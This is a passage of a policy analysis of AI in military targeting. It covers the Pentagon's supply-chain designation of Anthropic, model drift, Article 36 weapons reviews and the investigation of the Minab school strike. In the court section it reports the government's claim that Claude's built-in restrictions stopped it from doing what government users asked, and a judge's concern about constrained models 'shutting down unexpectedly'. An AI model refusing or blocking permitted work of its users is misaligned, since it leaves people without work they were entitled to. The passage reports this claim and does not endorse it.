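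The case for the designation rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude could "drift", or "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. Michael used "drift" to mean a change the vendor makes to the model, not data drift.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in its favour on August 27, 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it publicly. The technical facts in Lin's order were undisputed. Once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, it doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Updating it requires training a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before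 approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. The majority relied on the influence Anthropic exercises before delivery. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

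The judges disagreed about whether the law requires bad intent. The majority held that the company's actions matter, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at subversive acts carried out by deception. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in the case, sides with Henderson in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and argues that the ruling treats openly negotiated contract terms as a threat. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

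The undisputed evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of tampering with a model already in use. The Pentagon later said that its designation had not depended on the company's access after deployment. MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this implausible. The government has a stronger point about new versions, because whoever trains a model decides much of how it will behave, and a buyer's tests cover only a sample of situations. But that is true of every vendor of such models, so it supports careful testing and a second supplier more clearly than it supports excluding one company.

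Claude doesn't find the objects in Maven's images, but a vision model delivered on the same terms would raise the same difficulty. Its developer would not know that snow had arrived, because it could not see the images. The military could see the snow but would have to ask the developer for a new model. To correct drift, a developer needs the same influence over the next version that worried the Pentagon.

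### Who can notice drift and who can correct it

In most of these arrangements, the military is better placed than the developer to notice drift. It has the images, the alerts and whatever ground truth exists. Its analysts may notice a tool getting worse before any statistical test detects it, as soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps did when the weather shifted. A developer without access to field data depends on the analysts' reports, but it can still warn users about conditions in which the model did badly in testing and supply a monitor that runs on the military's own network.

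The developer is usually better placed than the commander to correct the model, because it has the training data, the weights and the staff. In practice, it can't fix a model in the field if the military withholds new images, the contract doesn't pay for updates, or nobody installs the new version. The commander can act sooner by restricting or stopping the model's use, but can't make the model recognise objects it misses, such as a truck covered in snow.

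An organisation that sees the field data and controls retraining can both detect drift and correct it. The Navy is moving towards this with its underwater drones, and the NGA has been close to it with Maven, since it works with imagery and has produced its own models. If a drone sends nothing back and explodes on its target, the developer and the operator may not learn that the model has drifted until someone examines what it hit.

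## Tests and legal reviews before and after fielding

Before a machine-learning targeting system enters service, testers measure how well it works and lawyers decide whether the state can lawfully use it. Both rely on evidence gathered under conditions that may later change.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 places the duty to review new weapons on states, not on companies. The duty begins when a state studies a weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that a state can give the task to a committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander, as long as the reviewer has the legal expertise needed and understands the technology well. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's approval.

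More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but researchers know of fewer than 20 states that review new weapons. Most keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't check how thorough the reviews are.

A legal reviewer asks whether the weapon's normal or expected use would break any international law that binds the state. Buchan distinguishes this from a technical review of the weapon's efficiency. Accuracy still matters, because a commander can't reliably spare civilians with a weapon that confuses them with soldiers. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells the two apart well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of limits on its use.

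Such conditions can deal with drift that the reviewer anticipates. The invented drone detector, for example, finds 90% of military vehicles and flags 5% of civilian ones. If the reviewer wants at least 80% of its alerts to be correct, military vehicles must make up at least 18% of traffic. No treaty sets such a figure, but with a condition in this form, a commander would know that the approval no longer fits once the brigade has left, which would not be clear from a condition that mentioned only weather.

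According to Kwik, states often treat the legal review as a single step just before adoption. That works for an artillery shell, which will usually perform next year as it did in testing, but it works badly for a detector, whose error rate depends on the vehicles, weather and disguises it encounters. An approval based on summer images remains in force in winter, even though the detector may make more errors in snow.

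### A frozen model in a changed environment

A detector whose model stays fixed is still the weapon that the lawyers approved, even when winter changes its input data. Buchan argues that an existing weapon counts as "new" under Article 36 only after a material change to the weapon, means or method, so states don't have to review AI systems continuously. Australia takes a broader approach and plans to continue reviewing autonomous weapons while they are in service. Buchan's reading fits the treaty's wording better. Kwik, who favours continued reviews, also finds it difficult to find a duty to conduct them in that wording.

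A commander must still take snow into account, because the original approval may exclude it and the duty to take precautions applies to every attack. Some states also review a weapon again when they plan to use it differently. The United Kingdom does so after any change in a system's "use or capability", which would probably include moving a desert detector to the Arctic.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) has more detailed triggers for new approval. It requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three before fielding, with exceptions such as some defensive systems under an operator's supervision. The weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets, intended environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

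Kwik reads this rule as covering changes in the environment. But the directive applies it to "modified versions" and variants of approved weapons, so it may not cover a weapon whose hardware and software haven't changed. The words "intended" and "expected" leave another gap. If an enemy starts moving fuel in bread vans, nobody's plans for the weapon have changed, and the disguise becomes an expected countermeasure only after someone notices it.

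Monitoring could fill that gap. Before fielding, the officials must confirm that the military has a way to detect and deal with changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data or use that could cause failures. The directive doesn't specify what to measure, how often, or how large a decline should prompt a new review. Monitoring only the overall error would miss the brigade's departure, which lowered that error but made most alerts wrong.

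Kwik also describes a hypothetical case in which neither the weapon nor its surroundings have changed. Drones kill several civilians because their model misclassifies people in traditional clothing when the fabric's pattern appears at a particular angle. The flaw was there from the start, but extensive testing missed it. Kwik calls discovering such a flaw an "epistemic transformation", a change in what people know, and points out that most rules on repeat reviews apply only to factual changes.

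More testing reduces this problem but can't remove it. If the flaw affects one in 20,000 views of a person, a test with 10,000 views has about a 39% chance of revealing it. Even a test with 60,000 views would miss it about 5% of the time. A fleet of drones that captures 10,000 views a day would encounter the flaw about 15 times in a month.

The best trigger for a new review of a frozen model is evidence about its results. If verified checks show that the detector has fallen below the figures its approval relied on, or field reports reveal a serious flaw, the state should review it again, whatever the cause. The state should also review the detector before a planned move to a new region, while there is still time to test.

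### Retrained models and models that learn in use

Retraining creates a new version whose behaviour may change in ways the developers didn't intend. Whether the change is material enough to require a new legal review depends on the facts. In Buchan's examples, software for defending a state's own networks needs a new review if developers modify it to attack the enemy's networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. Retraining a detector on striped trucks falls between these examples, because its task is the same but it may start to flag civilian vans with bold logos.

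The legal significance of retraining depends on how it changes the model's behaviour, regardless of how many parameters it changes. Suppose developers test the old and new versions on the same verified images and find that recall for painted trucks has risen from 40% to 85%, but the false-alarm rate for civilian vans has risen from 2% to 6%. On a road with 900 civilian vans, the new version would raise 54 false alerts instead of 18. A legal reviewer should see these results before the new version enters service, even if average accuracy has improved.

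The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" testing of any change made after the initial operational tests, to check that critical safety features still work as well as before. It requires new senior approval only if the change takes the weapon outside what officials approved. This is sensible, provided that the tests report separate results for groups such as civilian vans and heavy trucks.

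A model that keeps learning during use has no fixed version to test. Boulanin and colleagues, whom Kwik quotes, warned in 2020 that such learning could make a legal review "invalid immediately upon the use of the system". Kwik considers this concern valid but often overstated, because changing individual parameters doesn't fundamentally alter a model's behaviour. But small changes can add up, and it is hard to say which should trigger a review. A state could prohibit learning after deployment, or it could save the model at intervals and test each saved version before using it to select targets, in effect using a series of frozen models.

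### Faster reviews near the front

In the symposium scenario, tyres used to disguise tanks led to a software update. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers writing for the Lieber Institute, argue that forces may need to make such updates within hours. But a central legal office reviews the Army's weapons, and if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, they invalidate its earlier legal opinion. McKee and Colclough call this "a single point of failure" that can't keep pace with innovation at the front.

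They suggest letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews. Headquarters could also approve a base system and leave later modifications to commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war. For cases that stay at headquarters, they propose a streamlined board with AI-assisted screening to pick out the urgent ones. They also want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly and to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires another review.

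Approving a base system in advance seems the most useful option for retraining. Headquarters could specify which changes it allows and which tests each new version must pass. Local reviewers would still have to understand the results, and Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers have the technical knowledge, or the access to experts, to review complex AI on the battlefield. Local approval also doesn't speed up the gathering of evidence, because someone still has to verify dozens of cases.

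### Kwik's framework for learning from failures

Kwik (2025) accepts that testing will miss some failures and proposes a two-part process to stop them from happening again. In one part, "iterative review", every approval is provisional. The state collects data from the field without waiting for complaints and revises the approval when the data justify it. Commercial software developers and drug regulators already work in a similar way. In the clothing case, the state might respond to a new review by prohibiting the drones in regions where many people wear the patterns.

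Such a review would probably take longer than the month in which Kwik's imagined drones were killing civilians. Kwik therefore adds "iterative assessment in deployment", in which commanders monitor a system's effects on civilians and respond to what they find. If 15 platoons shared the fleet in the calculation above, each would see about one of the 15 errors, and each commander could take it for an isolated accident. The pattern would appear only if the platoons reported their errors to one another and to their superiors.

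A commander who learns of the pattern has to act before anyone knows the exact cause. In Kwik's example, the commander could reasonably stop using the drones, use them only after checking that no local civilians are in the area, or keep them for defence where no civilians are present. Using them wherever nobody is wearing distinctive clothing would be unreasonable, because the reports show only that the errors involve local civilians, and the link to clothing is still a guess.

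Kwik presents the framework as best practice, not as binding law, but argues that the duty to take precautions requires a commander to respond to a known risk. The framework also depends on the force acting in good faith and having the staff, surveillance aircraft and communications to follow up its attacks. Hathaway and Khan, whose research Kwik cites, found that the US military puts too few resources into collecting data after strikes, and that most assessments evaluate whether the attack achieved its military objective and rarely cover civilians. The framework will also help less against an enemy who changes disguises every few weeks, because the force may learn about a disguise only after the enemy has stopped using it.

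### Whether decision-support systems need review

Lawyers disagree about whether the review duty covers decision-support systems. Buchan argues that targeting software is a "means" of warfare, a term for equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. On this view, a state must review a system such as Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups, even though analysts check its suggestions and officers make the final decisions. The state would not have to review software that a military aircraft uses only for navigation.

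The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so whether it reviews targeting software depends on whether the software is an integral part of one. The Netherlands and Switzerland give the example of a targeting sensor built into a missile system, which a reviewer must consider along with the missile. Maven is harder to classify because it can pass targets to many weapons. The Pentagon's directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out targets to an operator, but exempts them from senior approval. It doesn't apply to systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the process from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new official definition.

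Drift gives a strong practical reason to adopt Buchan's view. If a detector mistakes a water truck for a launcher, the missile may fly where the operator sends it and still kill a civilian, and a review of the missile alone would not reveal the fault.

Tests of these systems also need to include the people who use them. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the companies behind large language models set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover military decision support. They call for testing the model together with its data, interface and operators, the command structure and the pace of work. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to validate a target. A trial that gave analysts five minutes for each alert would be a poor measure of how many errors they catch in 20 seconds.

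### Testing rules and staff in the United States

The Pentagon's directive requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For a vehicle detector, a realistic test would let an opposing team repaint, cover and reroute its trucks after seeing the first results. Testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Before fielding, senior officials check that the reprogramming is fast enough to correct errors that appear in use.

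The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, but it sets no minimum accuracy. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the process to specific weapons, so it is hard to judge how strict the reviews are in practice.

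On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed annually after that. The 2023 text was still in force a week after the order, but a revision on that schedule may have since changed the provisions on testing and monitoring.

In the memorandum, President Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires rigorous testing and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the Pentagon applied that definition to targeting models, testers would have to test a detector built for the desert in snow, even if nobody planned to use it there.

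Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm under a faster process. He warned that adversaries might cause such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Senators Coons and Reed (2026) proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put into law requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House version of the annual defence bill is less specific than the Senate's and defers more to the Pentagon. It also reports that it is uncertain whether the new rules will get through Congress.

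Testing and review rules also need people to carry them out. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a Pentagon report that Shoker and Dorsey cite. They call this a cut of about two-thirds, but it is about 78%. Hegseth also ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps, which includes the lawyers who review the Army's weapons. Shoker and Dorsey write that he has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks". That remark and the memorandum's complaint about bureaucracy are general arguments for speed, and don't explain why the centre needed fewer people.

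The centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven that could help users notice drift. For example, reliable information about where civilians are could show that residents have returned to a road, so users would know that more of the detector's alerts are likely to be false. The Pentagon also reports that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise, though this figure, like the one for the Navy's model updates, measures speed rather than accuracy.

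### Talks on a new treaty

Buchan argues that a state must also review a weapon again when the state's international obligations change, even if the weapon has not changed. States are considering adopting a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of governments and nongovernmental organisations want to regulate or ban them.

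States have also proposed voluntary measures at the UN talks. In 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States put forward a joint set of principles and good practices. France has recommended that states exchange information about their review procedures. Such exchanges could help the many countries that have no review procedure, but they would not show whether a particular detector works in snow.

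### What developers need to supply

A legal reviewer needs to understand how developers trained a model and what their tests found. Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions or refuse approval. For the invented vehicle detector, the developer could supply a short document with each version:

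| Information | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | Daytime drone images from two desert regions, April to September |
| Results by condition | Recall of 95% in the open and 70% under camouflage nets; false alarms on 24% of civilian heavy trucks; number of verified vehicles behind each figure |
| Settings | Results apply at an alert threshold of 0.5 |
| Known limits | No tests in snow, on painted vehicles or with radar images |
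| Monitoring needs | Verify the answers for 69 randomly chosen vehicles each month; suspend use if fewer than 84% are correct |
| Changes since the last version | Retrained on new truck types; results of both versions on the same test images |

A good result can mislead if it rests on only a few verified cases. If the detector flagged none of 30 ambulances in testing, its true false-alarm rate for ambulances could still be nearly 10%.

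Kwik suggests that states should require manufacturers to build monitoring into their systems, including a log of each input and output, like an aircraft's flight recorder. This would make repeat reviews cheaper, especially for states with few resources. A drone that explodes on its target would have to transmit its log first.

Article 36 binds states, so a state has to impose these duties on developers through contracts or national law. Other rules determine whether a developer who hides a known limit is guilty of a crime or liable for damages. The military needs to tell the developer where it plans to use the system. A developer can disclose conditions in which it never tested the detector, such as snow, even though it can't list failures that nobody has seen. The reviewer can then demand a test or forbid the detector's use in those conditions.

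## Finding the cause after a mistaken strike

Suppose a force learns in January that the missile launcher it destroyed in December was a water truck. Snow may have made its detector less accurate, or the detector may always have been bad at recognising water trucks. The target may have come from an old database entry, or the enemy may have made the truck look like a launcher. Someone may have set the alert threshold too low, or an operator may have ignored a warning. The timing of the strike doesn't show that snow caused the mistake, so an investigator has to test each explanation.

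### The records an investigator needs

The investigator first has to find out how the truck became a target. If planners took its location from a database and no detector examined it, drift in a detector can't have caused the strike. If a detector raised the alert, the investigator needs the exact version of the model, the image as the model received it, the score, the threshold in use, and a timed record of what the operator saw and did. The investigator also needs earlier test results, which may show that the error was there from the start.

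| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Drift | The delivered model did well on similar images from before the change and badly on images from after it |
| Defect at delivery | The model did badly on both, or failed on such images in its original tests |
| Stale target record | The target came from an outdated entry, and correcting the entry removes it from the list |
| Deception | Someone altered the object or planted a decoy, and the error disappears on unaltered objects of the same type |
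| Wrong threshold | The score was above the threshold in force but below the one that officials had approved |
| Human error | The operator had correct information or a warning on the screen, and enough time to act on it |

A mistaken strike can have more than one cause. An enemy that disguises its launchers as water trucks causes drift by deception, and an operator who knows about the trick can still be careless.

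### Replaying the image and testing similar ones

The investigator then runs the stored image through the delivered version again. A frozen model should return the same score that was logged. If it doesn't, the model, the surrounding software or the stored image has changed, and the investigator has to find out which before going further.

Investigators next run the image through the updated version of the model, if there is one. If it recognises the water truck, the image contained enough detail for a model to get it right. This result means little if developers used the same image for retraining, since the new model may have learned only that one answer. It also doesn't show that anyone could have built the new version before December.

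A single image can't separate drift from ordinary error, because detectors make mistakes in good weather too. The investigator therefore needs verified images of similar trucks from before and after the first snow. With 200 of each, the number of trucks that each version wrongly flags might look like this:

| | Before the snow | After the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered version | 10 (5%) | 48 (24%) |
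| Updated version | 10 (5%) | 14 (7%) |

These invented results point to drift that retraining could mostly have corrected. If the delivered version had flagged 48 trucks in both seasons, the cause would be a defect at delivery. Even if the results show drift, it may not have caused the December strike. If snow only adds errors, it accounts for 38 of the 48 winter errors, or 79%, and the truck that the force destroyed could be one of the other 10.

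Small samples leave much more doubt. With 20 images from each season, the delivered version might flag 1 truck before the snow and 5 after it. Even if snow had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Both sets of images should also come from the same kind of camera at the same height. Otherwise, the investigator may blame the snow for a fault in a camera that arrived in November.

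Replay can't reveal prior shift because the detector still treats each kind of vehicle as it did before. After the brigade in the earlier example leaves, every test gives the same result even though most of the detector's alerts are now wrong. The drift explains why the force now makes many more mistakes per 100 alerts, but not why the detector confused this truck with a launcher. The investigator has to reconstruct who was using the road to find this kind of drift, and then ask whether anyone tightened the checks after the brigade left.

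### The strike on the school in Minab

The best-known recent case in which people have blamed AI for a targeting mistake is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Missiles hit the school on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. The building had once been inside the base's perimeter.

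Hours after the strike, Iran's state broadcaster put the death toll at 40, and state media later raised it to 168. On April 9, the prosecutor of Minab County, Ebrahim Taheri, lowered it to 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has since identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children, in a record last updated on October 8. Some reports still give 168, but the prosecutor's count and the Airwars list are more detailed and nearly agree.

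A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which concerns the state's responsibility. An investigator looking for the technical cause needs to find out how the school got onto the target list.

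### What US investigators found

The Pentagon has published no findings. The fullest account comes from officials involved in its internal review, who described three failures to Bloomberg: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much trust in Maven. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays their statements.

US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. According to Torpey, a commercial image showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings by 2018. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

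One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency is replacing it with an automated system, but the work is years behind schedule.

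The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the soccer pitch and playground markings were already there, so their age alone would not explain the mistake. Either the images were too coarse to show a playground, or nobody looked at them closely enough.

### What is known about the role of AI

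Planners fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven cut work on the target list from hours to minutes. According to the officials, some users at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictory intelligence, although it isn't clear why.

Palantir, Maven's integrator, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many bad records they miss or how many good ones they wrongly flag.

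In March, sources had told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The September account is mostly consistent with this, since people maintained the database and trusted the software to check it. David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His belief is plausible, but he was not reporting a finding.

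The Pentagon has not said whether a vision model examined recent images of the school, whether Claude handled the school's entry, or what Maven displayed to the people who approved the strike. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this check on the first day of a campaign.

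### Why Minab is not evidence of model drift

The published evidence suggests that the target record was out of date. The building had become a school, but its database entry still described a military site. There is no public evidence that any model had become less accurate, so the case is not evidence of model drift. That conclusion could change if the full findings show that a vision model processed recent images and labelled the school as a military building. Investigators would then have to test the model on similar buildings to learn whether it had drifted or had always been bad at recognising schools.

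The Pentagon could test the database explanation by giving Maven the same candidates with the school's entry corrected. If the site then drops off the list, the bad entry was decisive. If a language model helped rank the targets, one replay would not be enough, because such models can give different answers to the same request. If the system recommended the site in 97 of 100 runs with the old entry and in 2 of 100 with the corrected one, the bad entry would account for nearly all of the result.

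If drift in a vision model had caused the strike, the people who could test the model on new images and retrain it would have been best placed to prevent it. At Minab, retraining would not have corrected the false entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency could have connected the analyst's tool to the target database. The planners could have checked a current image or an online map, and the commander could have insisted on vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

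Palantir's responsibility is less clear. It did not create the false entry, and two people familiar with its contracts said that the government remains primarily responsible for data quality. But the features Palantir added later suggest that it could have built some check on outdated records before the war. The Pentagon may not have asked for one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

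Armies also make this kind of mistake when software plays little part. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with two US strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and a 2021 strike killed 10 civilians, including seven children, after US forces misidentified them.

### The September hearing in Washington

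On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. Critics at the hearing warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This was probably the hearing on AI and human rights that Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission had announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Two days after the hearing, Bloomberg published the officials' account of how much Central Command had trusted Maven.

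That account supports their warning about approval. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, left less time for extra confirmation. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from 10 people to one, and no one from any such Pentagon team reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

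Speed is only part of the explanation, though. The entry had been wrong for about a decade, and planners presumably chose many of the first day's targets before the war began. An officer with an extra hour would have caught the mistake only by looking beyond the database. Slower approval does little good unless the person approving uses the time to check an independent source, such as a recent image.

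Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is a failure to check the results of strikes afterwards, rather than whether a person or a machine decides. Such checks would not have saved the children in Minab, but they could stop a force from repeating an error. Without them, nobody can tell whether an AI tool is making strikes more or less accurate. Congress still lacks much of this information. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

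### Why the cause can stay unproved

In the Minab case, secrecy has been a bigger obstacle than a lack of evidence. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by March a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the delay since then was because failures going back years had to be examined. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not released them in late November.

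Outsiders therefore depend on anonymous officials and on a company with a commercial interest in the answer. Officials might blame the software to protect Central Command, or blame the analysts to protect the software programme. The accounts agree about the database, so that part is fairly secure. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much is harder to check without seeing what the staff saw. Brian Hudson points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that when a strike causes grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit or account publicly for what happened.

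In other cases, such as the Molniya strike, the image may not survive for investigators to replay. They could still recover code from similar drones and test it on pictures of the strike site, but they would not know what the camera captured in the last seconds before impact.

Finding the cause is also harder when several suppliers build a system, because the records are spread across organisations. One company may hold the vision model's test results and another the display software, while the military keeps the database and the users' requests. Anthropic, for instance, can't see what Pentagon users ask Claude. If six organisations each kept complete records for 90% of strikes, and their gaps were unrelated, an investigator would have a complete set of records for only about 53% of strikes. In the rest, each organisation could plausibly blame the part with no record.

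*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes similar difficulties with autonomous weapons. Opaque AI makes it harder to collect and assess information about an incident. With so many people involved, it can also be hard to establish when and where someone breached the law, and how one person's breach is linked to another's. On the other hand, digital logs and audits could make it easier to trace a decision to particular people, although Bo and colleagues write that the practical effects are "not well understood".

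### What logging could add

A useful log would record everything a replay requires, under one strike number and with synchronised clocks, so that investigators can combine the suppliers' records. It would also note the source of each target and the date when someone last verified it. At Minab, planners might have seen from such a date, before the strike, that the entry was years old. If the log had also recorded any vetting, investigators would know whether it took place.

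Storage is rarely a good reason not to keep these records. If each alert takes up 5 megabytes, 1,000 alerts a day would add up to about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The log should also include a random sample of images that raised no alert, so that investigators can look for targets the detector missed.

Neither the unit that fired nor the company that built the software should be able to alter the log. At least one examiner outside the chain of command needs the clearance to read it and the computers to run the old versions of the model. Otherwise, a force could keep perfect logs and still leave the public waiting for answers, as it is with the Minab report, which officials say has been nearly finished for months.

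## Whether the developer caused the failure and could have foreseen it

Even if investigators show that drift caused a mistaken strike, the failure may not be the developer's own doing. Bo's sentence about data drift gives one reason why. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Opponents change their tactics in ways that are hard to foresee.
2. These changes can make a weapon system fail.
3. The law can impute a failure to a programmer only if the programmer could have foreseen the risk and had the job of preventing it.
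4. So the law can't impute some failures caused by data drift to a programmer.

Bo writes that drift "can" lead to a failure that isn't imputable, so the conclusion covers only some failures. It also requires some changes to be impossible for a careful programmer to foresee, because a careful programmer might still have anticipated a change that is merely hard to foresee.

The Asser Institute (2022), a research centre in The Hague where Bo was then a researcher, summarises Bo's wider argument that programmers' decisions keep shaping a weapon's behaviour after someone else starts operating it. On this view, programmers could be criminally responsible if they could understand and foresee the risk of a crime. Drift caused by an opponent may be an exception.

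Another passage in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* narrows the exception. Just before the sentence on drift, Bo discusses enemies who deliberately interfere with a weapon, for instance by disguising a target. In such cases, a programmer's responsibility depends partly on whether the weapon "could have been protected from foreseeable types of attacks". But a new disguise is also a change of tactics, and therefore a cause of drift. The two passages are consistent only if the exception is limited to cases where even the type of change was unforeseeable.

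### How specific a foreseeable risk must be

Few people would dispute that opponents will adapt to a successful detector. The resulting failures are what Holland Michel calls known unknowns. Whether a developer could have foreseen one of them depends on how specifically we describe it.

Suppose opponents could try 200 different disguises in a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of appearing and fooling the detector. Forty of these disguises alter a vehicle's surface. The chance that one particular pattern of stripes fools the detector that year is then 1%, but the chance that at least one altered surface does is 33%, and the chance that at least one disguise of any kind does is 87%. If the stripes do fool the detector, all three descriptions fit that same failure.

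Philosophers disagree about how specifically a consequence must be foreseeable for someone to be morally responsible for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas hold that people are responsible for a consequence only if that specific consequence was foreseeable. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think it is enough if the general type of consequence was foreseeable.

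The argument for requiring that a specific consequence be foreseeable is that people can take precautions only against dangers they can identify. A developer who knows only that some pattern or other will fool the detector can't photograph that pattern or train the model on it. Every detector fails sometimes, so blaming the developer because it knew this would come close to blaming it for building a detector at all.

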